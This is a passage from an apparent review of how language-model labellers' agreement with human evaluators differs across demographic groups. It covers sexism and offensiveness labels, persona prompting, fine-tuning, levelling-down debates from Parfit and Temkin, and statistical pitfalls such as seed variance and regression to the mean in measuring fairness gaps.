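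With the best prompt for each model, four of the eleven passed the test on the whole pool of evaluators: the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1 Pro and the open-weight Gemma-3-12B. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, each time using only that group's labels. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, while the other three failed among Latinx evaluators.

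This is limited evidence of a gap that didn't show in the pooled result, because a failure means only that the data didn't show the model to be good enough. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests would fail at least one about half the time. All three models failed in the same group, but they were compared with the same human labels, so an unusual set of Latinx evaluators would affect all three results. The evaluators in this dataset also agree poorly with one another. Their alpha as a whole pool is 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test.

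### Does the closest group depend on the model?

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Ghost Annotator* that unadapted models, at least small ones, can agree more with some evaluators than with others. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on four content-moderation datasets. For each label, they calculated how unusual it was given the model's confidence, instead of scoring correct answers, and they summarised each evaluator by the three quartiles of these scores. They summarised the model in the same way, but used only its "ghost predictions", the cases where it chose a label that no human had chosen. They then ranked the evaluators by closeness to the model using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers.

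One dataset, of offensiveness ratings from many countries, had enough variety to compare ten groups by gender, age and region. If group made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in the closest quarter of evaluators. When the model's summary came from the same dataset, the closest group was different for every model:

| Model | Closest group | Share in closest quarter | Share for men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa |
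|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Women aged 30–50, Oceania | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Men aged 30–50, Indian cultural region | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Men aged 18–30, Arab cultural region | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Women aged 18–30, Indian cultural region | 32% | 18% |

The ranking became stable when the model's summary came from any of the other three datasets, with young men from sub-Saharan Africa always the furthest group and women aged 30–50 from Oceania always the closest. Lai and colleagues interpret this as a consistent bias, probably from the text that all the models were trained on.

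The numbers don't fully support that interpretation. The furthest group's share was 21% to 22%, which for 169 people is about one standard error below 25%, a gap that chance could easily produce in the lowest of ten groups. The stability is also suspicious, because with one of the three datasets, a Llama and a Qwen model have the same share to four decimal places in all ten groups. It seems more likely that the models' summaries hardly differed, so the ranking mostly reflects how the evaluators differ from one another. Even if the pattern is real, similarity to a model's most isolated answers is very different from what F1 measures.

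Larger models also differ in which gender they agree with most when asked about everyday rules of conduct. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules. They used a five-step scale to measure how far each model's answer was from the most common answer in each group. Five models were closest to men and six to women.

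The pattern by age was more consistent in that study, with nine of the 11 models closest to people aged 18–29 and the other two closest to those aged 30–39. This fits the finding by Mehrotra and colleagues that GPT-5.2 made its largest errors on people over 50. Galarnyk and colleagues also report that models leaned towards wealthier people, but three of the 11, including GPT-4o, were closest to the lowest income band. The study had only 100 evaluators and did not test these rankings for significance, so the results are best treated as leads for further research.

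### How stable are the gaps by race and gender?

The evidence for a White–Black gap in judgements of offensiveness is fairly good. The gap has the same direction in all five of Alipour and colleagues' datasets, and it also appears in the regression on individual labels, where unequal averages can't produce it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a newer study of 23 open models, also finds the gap. On a distance-based score from 0 to 1, it averages 0.089 before instruction tuning and 0.047 after.

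These studies are not fully independent, because Alipour, Brown, Occhipinti and their respective colleagues all used POPQUORN, as did Sun and Schäfer. An unusual group of Black evaluators in that dataset would affect all of these results. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since it ranges from two or three percentage points of exact matches to a quarter of the correlation scale. Other racial comparisons change direction too often to support a general claim.

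Whether models agree more with women or with men varies between datasets, between models, and even between two analyses by the same researchers. Occhipinti and colleagues put the average difference below 0.01. The two largest collections gave opposite results, so a model could still agree clearly more with women on a particular dataset. But a gap measured on EXIST tweets, for example, would be evidence only about those tweets and evaluators, and the literature shows no general tendency that could make up for a small sample.

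## How can one tell whether an adapted system has a smaller gap?

Researchers who find a gap usually try to shrink it. They change the baseline, for example with a new prompt or more training, and score the adapted system against the same groups. Two numbers can describe the result. With w for women, m for men, and a prime for the adapted system's scores, they are

$$\text{change in absolute gap} = |F1'_w - F1'_m| - |F1_w - F1_m|$$

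$$\text{change in signed gap} = (F1'_w - F1'_m) - (F1_w - F1_m)$$

The absolute change is negative when the gap narrows. The signed change is a difference in differences, and reordering its terms shows that it equals the women's gain minus the men's gain.

Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, prefer the signed form because two models can have gaps of the same size in opposite directions. Suppose a baseline scores 0.778 for women and 0.747 for men, and the adapted system scores 0.747 for women and 0.778 for men. The absolute gap stays at 0.031, while the signed gap goes from +0.031 to −0.031, a change of −0.062. The same change would be a narrowing if the original gap were +0.10, so publishing both signed gaps lets readers tell the two cases apart.

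Chouldechova and G'Sell compared COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, with a plain count of prior offences. The two had similar accuracy (66% and 64%) and true-positive rates (0.55 and 0.56), but they classified 32% of the 6,150 defendants differently. Among young men, the difference in false-positive rates between Black and white defendants was large for COMPAS and almost zero for the count. Similar overall scores are therefore poor evidence that an adaptation changed little.

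They also show that the change in a false-positive gap depends only on the cases that the two models classify differently. F1 has a more complicated denominator, but the changed answers still account for every difference in the counts used to calculate it. Reading the texts whose answers changed is an easy way to see what an adaptation did.

### Three cases, three views of fairness

| | Baseline F1 (women / men) | Adapted F1 (women / men) | Change in absolute gap | Change in signed gap |
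|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.778 / 0.747 | 0.747 / 0.778 | 0 | −0.062 |
| Levelling down | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.66 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Uneven improvement | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.75 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

In the levelling-down case, the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.02, but F1 drops for both groups. A system that kept women at 0.80 and raised men to 0.78 would have the same gaps in the last columns. In the uneven improvement, F1 rises for both groups but the gap doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, so the system would look like a failure in a paper that reported only gaps.

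Whether the adapted system is better depends on what fairness is supposed to achieve. Someone who cares only about equality wants the smaller gap, but others may give priority to the group with the lower score or want both groups to reach a minimum standard, here an F1 of 0.70.

| | Equality | Priority to the lower-scoring group | Minimum of 0.70 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | no preference | no preference | no preference |
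| Levelling down | adapted | baseline | baseline |
| Uneven improvement | baseline | adapted | adapted |

None of the three views separates the systems in the reversal case, because none depends on which group has the higher F1. Someone who thinks women's judgement of sexism should count for more would prefer the baseline. The last column also depends heavily on the minimum chosen. With a minimum of 0.65, every system in the levelling-down and uneven cases passes, so the standard doesn't help to choose between them.

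The priority view comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who states it in the lecture *Equality or Priority?* as "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." It concerns how badly off people are in absolute terms. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else lives lower down. Gains to the better-off still count, but for less. A stricter rule, maximin, counts only the lowest score. The two rules give the same results in the table because both groups lose in one case and gain in the other, but their results can differ when one group gains at the other's expense.

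These views are about people's welfare, and F1 is at best a rough proxy for that. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes "minimax" fairness from levelling up. Minimax fairness minimises the error of the worst-off group, which assumes that harm comes only from inaccuracy. Levelling up lets the designer specify the harm and cap it for every group. For a sexism classifier, the harm might be missed sexist posts, in which case the designer should set a minimum true-positive rate for every group.

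### What gets lost when a system levels down

The levelling-down scores could come from 200 texts on which both systems raise 90 flags:

| | Texts | Baseline flags | Adapted flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's majorities both say YES | 70 | 56 | 53 |
| Only the women's majority says YES | 40 | 24 | 15 |
| Both majorities say NO | 90 | 10 | 22 |

The women's F1 falls from 160/200 to 136/200, and the men's from 112/160 to 106/160. If the two systems differ on as few texts as possible, they differ on 24. On nine of these, the adapted system no longer flags a text that only women call sexist, so it now disagrees with the women's label and agrees with the men's. The other 15 are new errors by both groups' labels: three misses and twelve false alarms.

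The nine changes alone would have brought F1 to 0.74 for both groups and nearly closed the gap. The 15 errors then lowered it to 0.68 for women and 0.66 for men, which reopened a small gap.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to losses like those 15, which benefit nobody else. Their example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Developers can flag more of the uncertain cases among those patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. They can also close any remaining difference by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

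This can happen without anyone intending it. A program that must equalise recall while keeping accuracy high will change the least certain answers, because changing those reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such answers. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. In both, the lower group's rate rose and the higher group's fell. They also cite a review by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the recall gap by lowering average recall for every group.

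A legal settlement required Meta to even out which groups see certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) finds that Meta's fix reduced the disparities that the settlement measures. But the fix also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities, which the settlement did not prohibit.

Unlike the screening system, a classifier scored against women's and men's labels on shared texts gives each text a single answer, so a developer can't make it worse for women alone. On each of the 40 disputed texts, it can agree with one group only by disagreeing with the other. A fall in the women's score is therefore not levelling down by itself. Developers need a breakdown like the one above to tell whether men gained the agreement that women lost or both groups lost agreement.

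The views of fairness differ on the transfer to 0.74 for both groups. It is an improvement under equality and maximin, but it lowers the plain average of the two scores because women lose 0.057 and men gain 0.042. A follower of Parfit would accept it only if gains to men count at least 1.4 times as much as losses to women.

### Can a smaller gap be good in itself?

Parfit points out that if inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be in one way a change for the better, even if the better-off suffer some misfortune and nobody gains. On this view, it would be in one way better to blind the sighted. Many people find that absurd, and Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection.

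Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the conclusion but denies that it is absurd. It is unfair that some people are blind and others are not, so a world where everyone is blind is better in terms of fairness. It would still be wrong to blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Temkin thinks the objection is persuasive because of the principle that nothing can be worse if it is worse for nobody, and that this principle is false. For example, it is unjust for sinners to fare better than saints, even if neither group would be better off without the injustice.

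Parfit (2012) replied that we should reject a theory that is wrong about *which facts* make an outcome better, even if it gives the right verdict overall.

Neither side offers much support for advertising the fall from 0.10 to 0.02. On Temkin's view, the narrower gap has some value, but that value would have to outweigh a loss to both groups. The better defences are practical. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, temporarily suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, which put pressure on the state to extend the right. A developer could similarly hold back a system's performance to force a redesign, but would need a plan for that redesign. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers in the field seldom offer any such justification.

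Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a "minimum rate constraint", which requires every group to reach a chosen level of a measure such as recall. Lowering the better-served group's score does not help meet this constraint. In a demonstration on the Adult income data, women's rate of positive decisions rose to match men's while the men's rate stayed the same, with some loss of accuracy. But the trade-off curves come from training data, because Mittelstadt and colleagues wanted to avoid the noise in test data. The curves show which outcomes the constraint favors, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works on new cases.

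Minimum standards need careful wording. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns against requiring an equal share of each group to pass a threshold, since a developer could satisfy this by lowering the share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) instead combines equality with a baseline threshold for each group, which rules out levelling down. But if each group's threshold is its current F1 score, this would also forbid the transfer from 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.74 for both, which a common floor of 0.70 would allow.

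### The same texts and the same evaluators

A researcher should score the baseline and the adapted system on the same texts, against labels from the same evaluators. Much of the sampling noise then affects both systems alike and cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other.

In the 200-text example, the signed gap changed by −0.08. If the two systems differ on only 24 texts, the standard error of that change is about 0.031, and its 95% interval runs from −0.14 to −0.02. If the researcher had tested each system on a different set of 200 texts, the standard error would be about 0.051 and the interval would run from −0.18 to +0.02. Only the first interval excludes zero, so only the first result is clear evidence of a narrower gap.

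A paired bootstrap produces the interval without a special formula. It scores both systems on the same draws and records the change in the signed gap each time. With data like EXIST, the draws should again be whole blocks of evaluators. The intervals above are too narrow because they account only for the choice of texts.

Separate intervals for the two systems are a poor substitute, because overlapping intervals don't show how firmly the data support a change from one system to the other. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a comparison of fairness fixes for an early-warning system, gives a separate bootstrap interval for each method and group. For 42 people of unknown gender, the true-positive rate is 0.667 for the base system (interval 0.44 to 0.88) and 0.722 after a fix called GetFair (0.50 to 0.92). The published rates fit 18 positives and 24 negatives, so the apparent improvement is one more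 true positive, while false positives rose from 3 to 10.

Pairing doesn't make bootstrap intervals reliable for very small groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that resamples of a small group often leave a cell of the classification table empty, which makes the intervals too narrow and puts them in the wrong place. It recommends a Bayesian interval when any cell has a single-digit count.

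If the adaptation involves training or labelled examples in a prompt, the test should use evaluators whose labels the model has never seen. If a developer instead fine-tunes on some of the tweets that 18 women labelled and tests on the rest, a rise in the women's F1 might mean only that the model has learned those women's habits, such as how strict they are. In EXIST, the developer can prevent this by assigning each block entirely to adaptation or testing.

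Researchers do not always measure error on data kept separate from training. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, none of the computer-vision methods that Zietlow and colleagues reviewed used held-out data to determine error rates. Large vision models can reach zero error on their training data, so error rates measured there are a poor guide to error on new data.

### Thresholds fixed before the test

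Many classifiers output a score, and the developer picks the cut-off above which a text counts as sexist. Moving the cut-off changes how many texts the system flags, which can change the gap even if the model has learned nothing new. A developer who tries many cut-offs on the test set and keeps the one with the smallest gap is partly fitting noise.

It's better to choose both systems' cut-offs by the same rule on separate data. Chouldechova and G'Sell chose cut-offs that would label similar shares of defendants high-risk, 39% for COMPAS and 42% for the count of prior offences. Matching the shares makes it harder to mistake a stricter or laxer system for a fairer one.

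The researcher should also decide what counts as success before seeing the results, because limits chosen afterwards can be picked to justify nearly any outcome. One possible rule is that the absolute gap must fall by at least 0.03 and neither group's F1 may fall by more than 0.02, though other limits may be reasonable. The levelling-down system meets the first condition but fails the second, since F1 for women falls by 0.12.

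### One training run is not enough

Training a model twice on the same data with the same settings can produce quite different gaps. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports this for classifiers of toxic text. When only the random seed of the language model DeBERTa-L changed, its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but a measure of the difference in error rates between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer could therefore lower that measure from 0.30 to 0.11 by trying another seed, and present the drop as the result of a fairness method.

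Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated why gaps between groups vary from one training run to the next. They trained small neural networks to predict income from census data, 50 times under each set of conditions, and measured the gap in error rates between women and men. F1 stayed fairly stable while the gap varied widely. The gap depended little on the network's random starting weights and much more on the order of the training data, with the most recent examples mattering most.

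The gap also varied a lot from one pass through the data to the next, long after accuracy had settled. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest using the variation between passes in a single run to estimate the variation between runs, which takes less computation than training repeatedly. They also show that someone who controls the data order can set the gap almost at will within a single pass, even when the training includes a fairness method.

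Some published gains have not held up under this kind of check. Ganesh and colleagues report that Silvio Amir and colleagues re-examined fairness methods for clinical texts and found no statistically significant improvement once they accounted for randomness in training.

These experiments compare groups of people or texts, not groups of evaluators. Gaps between groups of evaluators probably vary between runs too, because Ganesh and colleagues trace the variation to cases where the model's predictions are uncertain, and these are likely to include texts on which women and men disagree. If the F1 gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between one baseline run and one adapted run has a standard error of 0.042 from this source alone. Five runs of each system reduce it to 0.019. Changing the prompt involves no training, but repeated runs are still worthwhile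 when the model samples its answers, because the results can vary. The paper should report the average and spread across runs, not the best run.

### Why the largest gap tends to shrink by itself

Developers usually try to fix the classifier for the group with the largest measured gap. Because of regression to the mean, that gap will tend to be smaller the next time it is measured, even if the fix did nothing. A measured gap is the true gap plus noise, and noise is likely to have enlarged the largest of several measured gaps. The noise in new data has no tendency to enlarge the same gap again.

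Suppose a researcher measures the gaps for ten independent pairs of groups, each with a true gap of zero and a standard error of 0.04. The largest of the ten absolute gaps will average about 0.075. If the researcher then applies a method that has no effect to that pair and measures it again on new data, the absolute gap will average 0.032, so the method will appear to have removed more than half of the gap.

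Real differences reduce the effect without removing it. If true signed gaps vary around zero with standard deviation τ, the standard error is s, and both follow normal distributions, a measured gap of g will on average be

$$g \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

on new data. With τ and s both 0.04, a measured gap of 0.10 falls to 0.05 even if nobody touches the model.

The remedy is to choose the group on one set of data and then score *both* systems on another, with new texts and new evaluators. The baseline's gap will shrink there too, so the shrinkage won't be mistaken for an effect of the adaptation. Choosing among adaptations requires the same precaution. If a developer tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that measurement probably understates the prompt's true gap, and only a test on new data can show by how much.

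A developer who mistakes a chance gap for a real one could also harm a system that had been treating the groups equally. Lum and colleagues warn that retraining a model under fairness constraints will probably make it less useful for every group.

### A minimal results table

Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that standard practice reduces two groups' results to a single measure of inequality, which hides who gained and who lost. Some papers do report results for each group. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (2023) plots the changes in true-positive rates and gaps separately for men and women in each profession. *MOTOR* (2023), which presents a model that predicts medical events, lists each group's score under the strongest older model and the new one, with an interval for the change. Women's scores rose from 0.799 to 0.856 and men's from 0.790 to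 0.845. The score for American Indian and Alaska Native patients fell by 0.022, but the interval runs from −0.209 to +0.171, so the data are compatible with a large loss or a large gain.

For an F1 gap, the table also needs the signed gap, an interval for its change, and the error rates. Here it is for the levelling-down example, with intervals that allow only for the choice of texts:

| | Baseline | Adapted | Change (95% interval) |
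|---|---|---|---|
| Women's F1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.07) |
| Men's F1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 (−0.08 to +0.01) |
| Signed gap (women minus men) | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| Women's true-positive rate | 0.73 | 0.62 | −0.11 |
| Women's false-positive rate | 0.11 | 0.24 | +0.13 |
| Men's true-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Men's false-positive rate | 0.26 | 0.28 | +0.02 |

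The gap narrowed and the women's score fell, both by more than chance would easily explain. The drop in the men's score could be noise. All four error rates rose, which a reader would not know from seeing only that the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.02.

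## What have prompting and fine-tuning done to the gaps?

Telling a model in the prompt whose judgement to imitate has mostly failed to narrow the gaps between groups, and in several experiments it widened them. Fine-tuning on people's own answers has raised agreement far more than prompting has, but the gaps have narrowed in some cases and widened in others.

An ordinary classifier gives one answer per tweet, but prompting and fine-tuning can both produce a different answer for each group. With a persona prompt or a separate model for each group, a developer can get a YES for women and a NO for men on the same tweet. The researcher then scores each group's labels against the answers produced for that group, and both scores could in principle be perfect.

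Mohammadi and colleagues report an F1 for each group of evaluators, but they group people by similar labelling habits rather than by gender or age. Most of the other studies use measures that don't convert into F1, such as correlations, chance-corrected agreement, average errors or distances between ratings.

### Profiles that moved models away from minority groups

Occhipinti and colleagues tested persona prompting on 23 open models. They used 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 English texts, judging the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. Eleven models are base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. Each model rated the texts first with no profile and then with a profile giving one or two attributes from gender, age,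 race and education.

Instead of taking one answer from the model, the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each rating and compared these with the shares of a group's evaluators who chose each rating. Here is one comment, which attacks politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies:

| Offensiveness | 1 (not at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
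| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama 70B, man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama 70B, woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The score depends on how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the model's row into the group's row. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the model's and the group's total shares for ratings 1 to k, it is

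$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the two rows are at opposite ends of the scale. With no profile, Llama scores 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. With the matching profiles, it scores 0.91 and 0.67. Both scores rise, but the gap doubles from 0.12 to 0.24.

Without a profile, the White–Black gaps are 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to misplacing about a fifth more of the probability by one step for Black evaluators than for White ones.

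Profiles improved the base models' scores for every group. For the instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero because scores rose for White people and men but fell for women, Asian people and Black people. The largest loss, 0.033, was for Black evaluators. The score for White evaluators rose slightly, so the gap between Black and White evaluators grew from about 0.05 to about 0.08. Less advantaged groups did not always lose, since scores rose for people with a high-school education and fell for people with graduate degrees.

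The losses were mostly in offensiveness, where the profile of a Black woman lowered the score by 0.087. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black evaluators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype of who takes offence.

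Exaggeration alone can't explain the loss for Black evaluators. It would move a model that started at the overall average from 0.052 too low to 0.028 too high, which is an improvement. The instruction-tuned models had probably started too high already, so any upward push made them worse. This fits the results for politeness, which the models underrated at first. Upward pushes tended to improve the politeness scores, even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

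Rewording the prompt didn't help. When the instruction-tuned models stated the profile themselves in a mock interview, the effect was negative for all sixteen groups. Larger models agreed better with people overall, but adding a profile to the prompt improved their scores no more than it improved small models' scores.

### Correcting for unequal numbers of evaluators

Many texts had only one Black or Asian evaluator, which can lower a group's score on this measure just as it lowers a correlation. Suppose a group's ratings of a text divide 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% over the five options, and a model predicts the same split. The model scores 1 against a very large sample from the group but averages 0.70 against one evaluator drawn at random, because one person picks a single option while the prediction is spread over all five.

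Occhipinti and colleagues corrected for this by keeping one randomly chosen evaluator per group for each text, recalculating every gap, and averaging the results over 20 draws. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few changed direction, so much of the 0.089 probably reflects the number of people who rated each text. The instruction-tuned models' gaps shrank too, but all twelve models still agreed more with White evaluators. The correction equalises the number of labels, but not how much members of a group disagree with each other.

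The researchers also counted how often a model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one. By this measure, the instruction-tuned models' racial gaps were mostly larger, and the effect of a profile kept its direction for 14 of 16 groups. Unequal numbers of raters affect the findings about profiles less, because those findings compare two predictions with the same people's ratings.

Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, also found uneven effects. They asked nine models questions such as how offensive a White person would find a text, and measured the distance between the answer and that group's average rating. Naming the group reduced GPT-3.5's error for Black evaluators on offensiveness but did not change GPT-4's. On politeness, it increased both models' errors for Black evaluators.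 These results are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 and the Tulu2 models often declined to rate offensiveness when the question mentioned Black people.

### Personas on EXIST tweets

Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, had five models classify 7,958 EXIST tweets with no persona, with a female persona and with a male persona. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. The table shows each model's agreement with women minus its agreement with men, calculated from their results. In the last column, agreement with women is based on the female persona's answers and agreement with men on the male persona's.

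| Model | No persona | Female persona | Male persona | Matching personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Mistral | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Qwen | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

All five models initially agreed more with women than with men. Changing the persona for everyone barely altered the gap, while matching the persona to the group widened it for three models and narrowed it for two.

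For every model, one of the two personas produced higher agreement than the other with both women and men. GPT-4's alpha with men was 0.336 when the prompt described a man and 0.360 when it described a woman. The personas therefore changed how well a model did the task overall, and there is little sign that they gave it a man's or a woman's view of sexism.

Magnossão de Paula and colleagues report confidence intervals narrower than 0.001, which seems far too narrow for about 8,000 tweets. The smaller changes in the table, such as the fall from 0.044 to 0.038, could easily be noise.

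With age personas, GPT-4 improved for all three age bands, but the difference between the best and worst bands grew from 0.017 to 0.029. As with uneven improvement in F1, whether this is progress depends on whether equality or the lowest score matters more.

Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues queried two small models six times per tweet to imitate EXIST's six evaluators, then correlated the share of YES answers with the share of evaluators who said YES. Without a profile in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation was 0.546 with women and 0.520 with men. With gender in the prompt, the correlations fell to 0.345 and 0.381, so the gap grew from 0.027 to 0.036 and men now had the higher correlation. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's correlations and its gap of about 0.02 hardly changed.

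In both models, the neutral prompt had the highest correlation with every gender and age group. Part of that advantage may be an artefact, because the neutral prediction averages six answers and a prediction for one gender averages only three. Llama's collapse may also be partly due to the prompt's wording. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues chose the wording that did best on average across several kinds of profile, but for gender alone it was the worst of the three they tried.

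*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* likewise reports limited, inconsistent and sometimes negative effects of personas on sexism labelling. The paper's explanation is that demographic attributes account for only about 8% of the variance in the human labels. Even a model that used a profile perfectly would get little information from it about how a particular person labels.

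### When the profile gets longer

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the available attributes on five open models and five datasets, and found that agreement usually peaked when the profile included one to three attributes. For toxicity, Mistral-7B's weighted kappa (a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses) rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 with sexual orientation and political affiliation. No model did best with all eight attributes. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile.

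The peak is partly due to selection. There are 56 ways to choose three attributes out of eight but only one way to use all eight, so the best set of three is more likely to score well by luck. Luck can't fully explain the peak, though, because there are even more ways to choose four attributes (70), and agreement usually peaked with fewer than four.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured overall agreement rather than gaps between groups, but they also checked whether the groups within an attribute, such as liberals and conservatives, respond to the same words in similar ways. Prompting was more promising for attributes whose groups did. If that holds generally, persona prompts work worst for attributes whose groups react differently, which is where distinguishing between groups matters most.

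### Fine-tuning that narrows one gap and widens another

In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of ironic texts to compare a model trained on majority labels with one trained to preserve disagreement by predicting the share of evaluators who chose each label. The second model, which still gave every group the same output, matched both women's and men's judgements better, but the gap between the two groups did not narrow.

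They attribute this to the shared model giving only one output per text, which means it can't weight women's and men's judgements differently. The gap could still narrow, though, because a single output can move closer to the judgements of the group with the lower score.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, combined profile prompts with fine-tuning. They used survey answers rather than labels on texts, from 2,012 people in Singapore who answered 214 questions about their values. The models had to predict a subgroup's most common answer from a profile such as "Chinese, Buddhist". Tan and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on 50 subgroups and tested them on 48 others, whose combinations of attributes were not in the training data.

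Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, and the average error, as a share of each question's answer scale, fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Tan and colleagues measured inequality as the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup scores, divided by the highest. This relative gap narrowed from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy but widened from 0.280 to 0.336 for error. They conclude that accuracy can hide a growing inequality because it counts small and large errors as equally wrong.

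The division matters as much as the choice between accuracy and error. These are the results for subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest accuracy | 0.489, 0.381 | 0.677, 0.552 |
| Difference | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| Difference / highest | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Highest and lowest error | 0.313, 0.232 | 0.215, 0.145 |
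| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Difference / highest | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The plain differences moved in the opposite directions, wider for accuracy and narrower for error. Errors shrank for everyone, so a given difference became larger relative to them. If Tan and colleagues had scored closeness (1 minus the error) in the same way, the relative gap would have narrowed from 0.11 to 0.08. The claim that training widened the gap in error is correct in relative terms, but it depends on a choice that many readers would not notice.

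Some of the changes are also small. Each subgroup's accuracy is based on about 213 questions, so chance could account for a change of 0.017 in the plain difference. The improvement in every subgroup is much clearer. The smallest gain was 15.5 percentage points, for Malay people aged 55–64, who had the second-lowest accuracy before training.

### One model for each way of labelling

Mohammadi and colleagues trained separate models for different groups of EXIST evaluators. They sorted the 348 English evaluators into three clusters by how often each person said YES, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their answers were divided. The clusters' average YES rates were 22%, 44% and 64%. The clusters showed no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country, so the results are evidence about labelling habits, not demographic gaps.

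Every version started from GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the macro-F1, out of 100, of each cluster's model against that cluster's majority labels. The gap is calculated from these scores as the largest minus the smallest.

| Method | Low-YES cluster | Middle cluster | High-YES cluster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.4 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 17.1 |
| Persona prompts describing each cluster | 64.0 | 64.6 | 61.7 | 2.9 |
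| Fine-tuning on own cluster's labels | 73.2 | 87.4 | 76.8 | 14.2 |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 72.7 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 12.8 |
| Preference training on own cluster only | 49.6 | 84.3 | 48.7 | 35.6 |
| Preference training with shared examples | 75.9 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 11.0 |
| Reward-based training | 73.9 | 88.2 | 77.9 | 14.3 |

The persona prompts have by far the smallest gap, but mixed fine-tuning scores between 9 and 21 F1 points higher for each of the three clusters. Compared with the unadapted model, the persona prompts narrowed the gap mostly by raising scores, since the high-YES cluster gained 12.4 points and the low-YES cluster lost 2.4.

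Mixed fine-tuning used each cluster's own majority labels, plus tweets on which all the clusters agreed and tweets labeled by the majority of all six evaluators. It brought the models' YES rates very close to their clusters' rates. The unadapted model flagged only about 15% of tweets, which is probably why it performed worst on the high-YES cluster.

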